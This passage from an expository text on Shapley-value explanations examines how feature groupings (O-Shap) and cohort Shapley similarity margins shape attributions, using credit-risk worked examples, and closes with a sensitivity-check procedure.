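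Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, also argue that Owen values depend critically on the groups. They say that SHAP's grid can split an object into pieces, and that a standard method of clustering pixels by colour and position can merge unrelated regions. Their method starts with edge detection and builds finer regions by merging pixels, with rules that keep the levels consistent. They compared it with seven versions of SHAP on five image data sets and one tabular data set, using running time and five measures of quality, and report better explanations with less computation. The merging rule also uses information about attributions, so attributions help determine the groups that are then used to divide the credit.

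Their theoretical argument is less convincing, because the Owen value violates one of the axioms they say it satisfies. Zhou and colleagues replace the null player property with an axiom that gives zero to every member of a group if the group as a whole never changes the prediction. They state that only the Owen value satisfies this axiom together with three others. But suppose missed payments always add 6 points to the risk of default and a long credit history always subtracts 6. Grouped together, they never change the prediction, yet their Owen values are 6 and −6. This result is more useful to a lender than zeros, because the axiom would remove missed payments from the explanation just because the analyst had grouped them with a feature that cancelled them out.

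### How similar is similar enough?

Cohort Shapley needs no groups, but its similarity rules also change the attributions. Let $\Delta$ be the explained case's prediction minus the overall mean prediction. If matching is exact and no other case shares any value with the explained case, then $v(S) = \Delta$ for every non-empty $S$, so each of the $d$ features gets $\Delta/d$, whether or not the model uses it.

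At the other extreme, every case counts as similar on every feature. Each cohort is then the whole data set, so $v(S) = 0$ for every $S$. Every credit is therefore zero, and the gap remains unexplained.

The rules can also differ between features. If similarity on feature $j$ requires an exact match on a unique value and every case counts as similar on the other features, then $v(S)$ equals $\Delta$ when $S$ contains $j$ and zero otherwise, so feature $j$ gets the whole gap. An analyst could therefore give all the credit to any feature with unique values without changing the model or the data.

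Less extreme choices can also change the explanation. Consider six made-up applicants, of whom the first is the one to explain:

| Applicant | Income ($1,000) | Debt ($1,000) | Predicted default (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 33 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 38 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 60 | 22 | 12 |
| 5 | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 80 | 9 | 4 |

The average prediction is 12 percent, so the gap for the first applicant is 18 points. Different margins divide these points as follows:

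| Income margin | Debt margin | Credit of income | Credit of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact match | exact match | 9 | 9 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| exact match | everyone similar | 18 | 0 |
| everyone similar | exact match | 0 | 18 |
| everyone similar | everyone similar | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows both use reasonable margins but rank the two features differently. With an income margin of $5,000, the income cohort contains the first two applicants, and their average prediction is 24 percent. A margin of $10,000 adds the third applicant, whose prediction is only 6 percent, and lowers the average to 18 percent.

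An irrelevant feature can even rank first. If we add a customer number that must match exactly and keep the margins at $5,000 for income and $3,000 for debt, the customer number gets 8.5 points, income 5.5 and debt 4, because the customer number alone identifies the applicant. Analysts would not normally include a customer number on purpose, but an exact loan amount or a postcode with few residents could have a similar effect.

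### Margins and small cohorts

Mase and colleagues used two similarity rules, one with a margin of a tenth of the feature's full range and the other with a margin of a tenth of the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles. The two can give very different results when a feature has extreme values. If fares run from £0 to £500 but most passengers paid less than £40, a tenth of the full range is £50, so most passengers would count as similar on fare. The percentile rule leaves out the most extreme 5 percent at each end, so its margin depends less on a few expensive tickets.

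Narrow margins quickly lead to small cohorts. Suppose a data set has 506 areas, each similarity rule accepts a fifth of them, and the features are independent. One feature leaves about 101 areas, two leave 20, three leave 4 and four leave fewer than one other area. With 13 features, those that enter late can barely change the cohort. Cohorts shrink more slowly when the features are dependent or the margins are wider. Mase and his co-authors acknowledge that the average of a very small cohort may be poorly determined, but argue that it is still much better determined than a prediction at an impossible point.

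They also mention Gelman and Park, who suggest that as few as three levels may be enough when an analyst divides a continuous variable into categories. Mase and his co-authors used more levels and leave the best number to future research. Three levels would make cohorts larger, but 13 features would still have about 1.6 million possible combinations. The one-tenth rules are therefore reasonable starting points rather than tested standards.

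### The catch-22

Mase and his co-authors write that their method "does not escape the catch-22" described by Kumar and her co-authors, in which the marginal method relies on impossible points and the conditional method relies on a distribution that is usually unknown. They note that cohort credits depend on the similarity rules, which can be an advantage or a burden.

Grouping has a similar problem. Both value functions give the same totals for independent groups, but to find such groups an analyst needs to know which features are dependent. This is part of the knowledge that was missing for the conditional method. It is easier to get than the features' full distribution, but the coin example shows that an analyst can still get it wrong. Groups based on the model avoid this problem, but they can leave near-copies in separate groups, where the two value functions may still give different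 totals.

Hama and colleagues agree that defining similarity is a burden, but they defend stating the rules openly. They point out that a machine-learning model that estimates conditional expectations also determines, in effect, which cases are similar, but in a way that is hard to see. If such a model treats applicants earning $30,000 and $38,000 as alike, nobody may ever find out. With cohort Shapley, the lender has to write down how close two incomes must be to count as similar, and an applicant can object to that rule.

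This is a good argument for stating the rules, but stating them doesn't prevent abuse. A lender that wanted to emphasise debt over income could choose the $10,000 margin in the example, and the rule would look sensible. An outsider would notice the problem only after trying another margin. Comparing attribution methods can't settle which margin is right either because, as Mase and colleagues point out in their overview, the methods define importance differently, so there are no known true attributions to compare them with. The analyst has to justify the choice and show how much the results depend on it.

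### A practical sensitivity check

A simple check would follow these steps:

1. Before calculating any credits, write down the groups or margins and the reason for each. This makes it harder to choose them for the sake of a convenient answer.
2. Choose some reasonable alternatives. For groups, these could be a grouping by meaning, clusters at MIC distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the model's own interactions. For cohorts, halve and double each margin, first one at a time and then all together.
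3. Recalculate the credits. Cohort Shapley can reuse the stored predictions, and a group game with only a few groups is quick to recompute.
4. For groups, compare the marginal and conditional totals. A large gap means that the groups still depend on each other in ways that affect the prediction.
5. For cohorts, record how many cases each cohort contains, and add a column of random numbers with a margin chosen in the same way as the others. If the random column gets as much credit as a real feature, the real feature's credit is not good evidence of its importance.
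6. Report the range of each credit, and say whether its sign or rank changed.

In the product example, the three pairings give feature 3 a conditional credit between 1/2 and 3/4, and each copy a credit between 0 and 1/4. An analyst could safely report that feature 3 has the largest credit, but not which copy matters more. For the applicant with an income of $30,000, income and debt raised the predicted risk under both reasonable sets of margins, and only their order changes.

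If the model uses both income and debt, a lender could list both as reasons for a refusal, since their order matters less than whether each appears. If a reason drops out of the top four under some margins, the lender should find out which margins cause this and whether it could defend them to the applicant.
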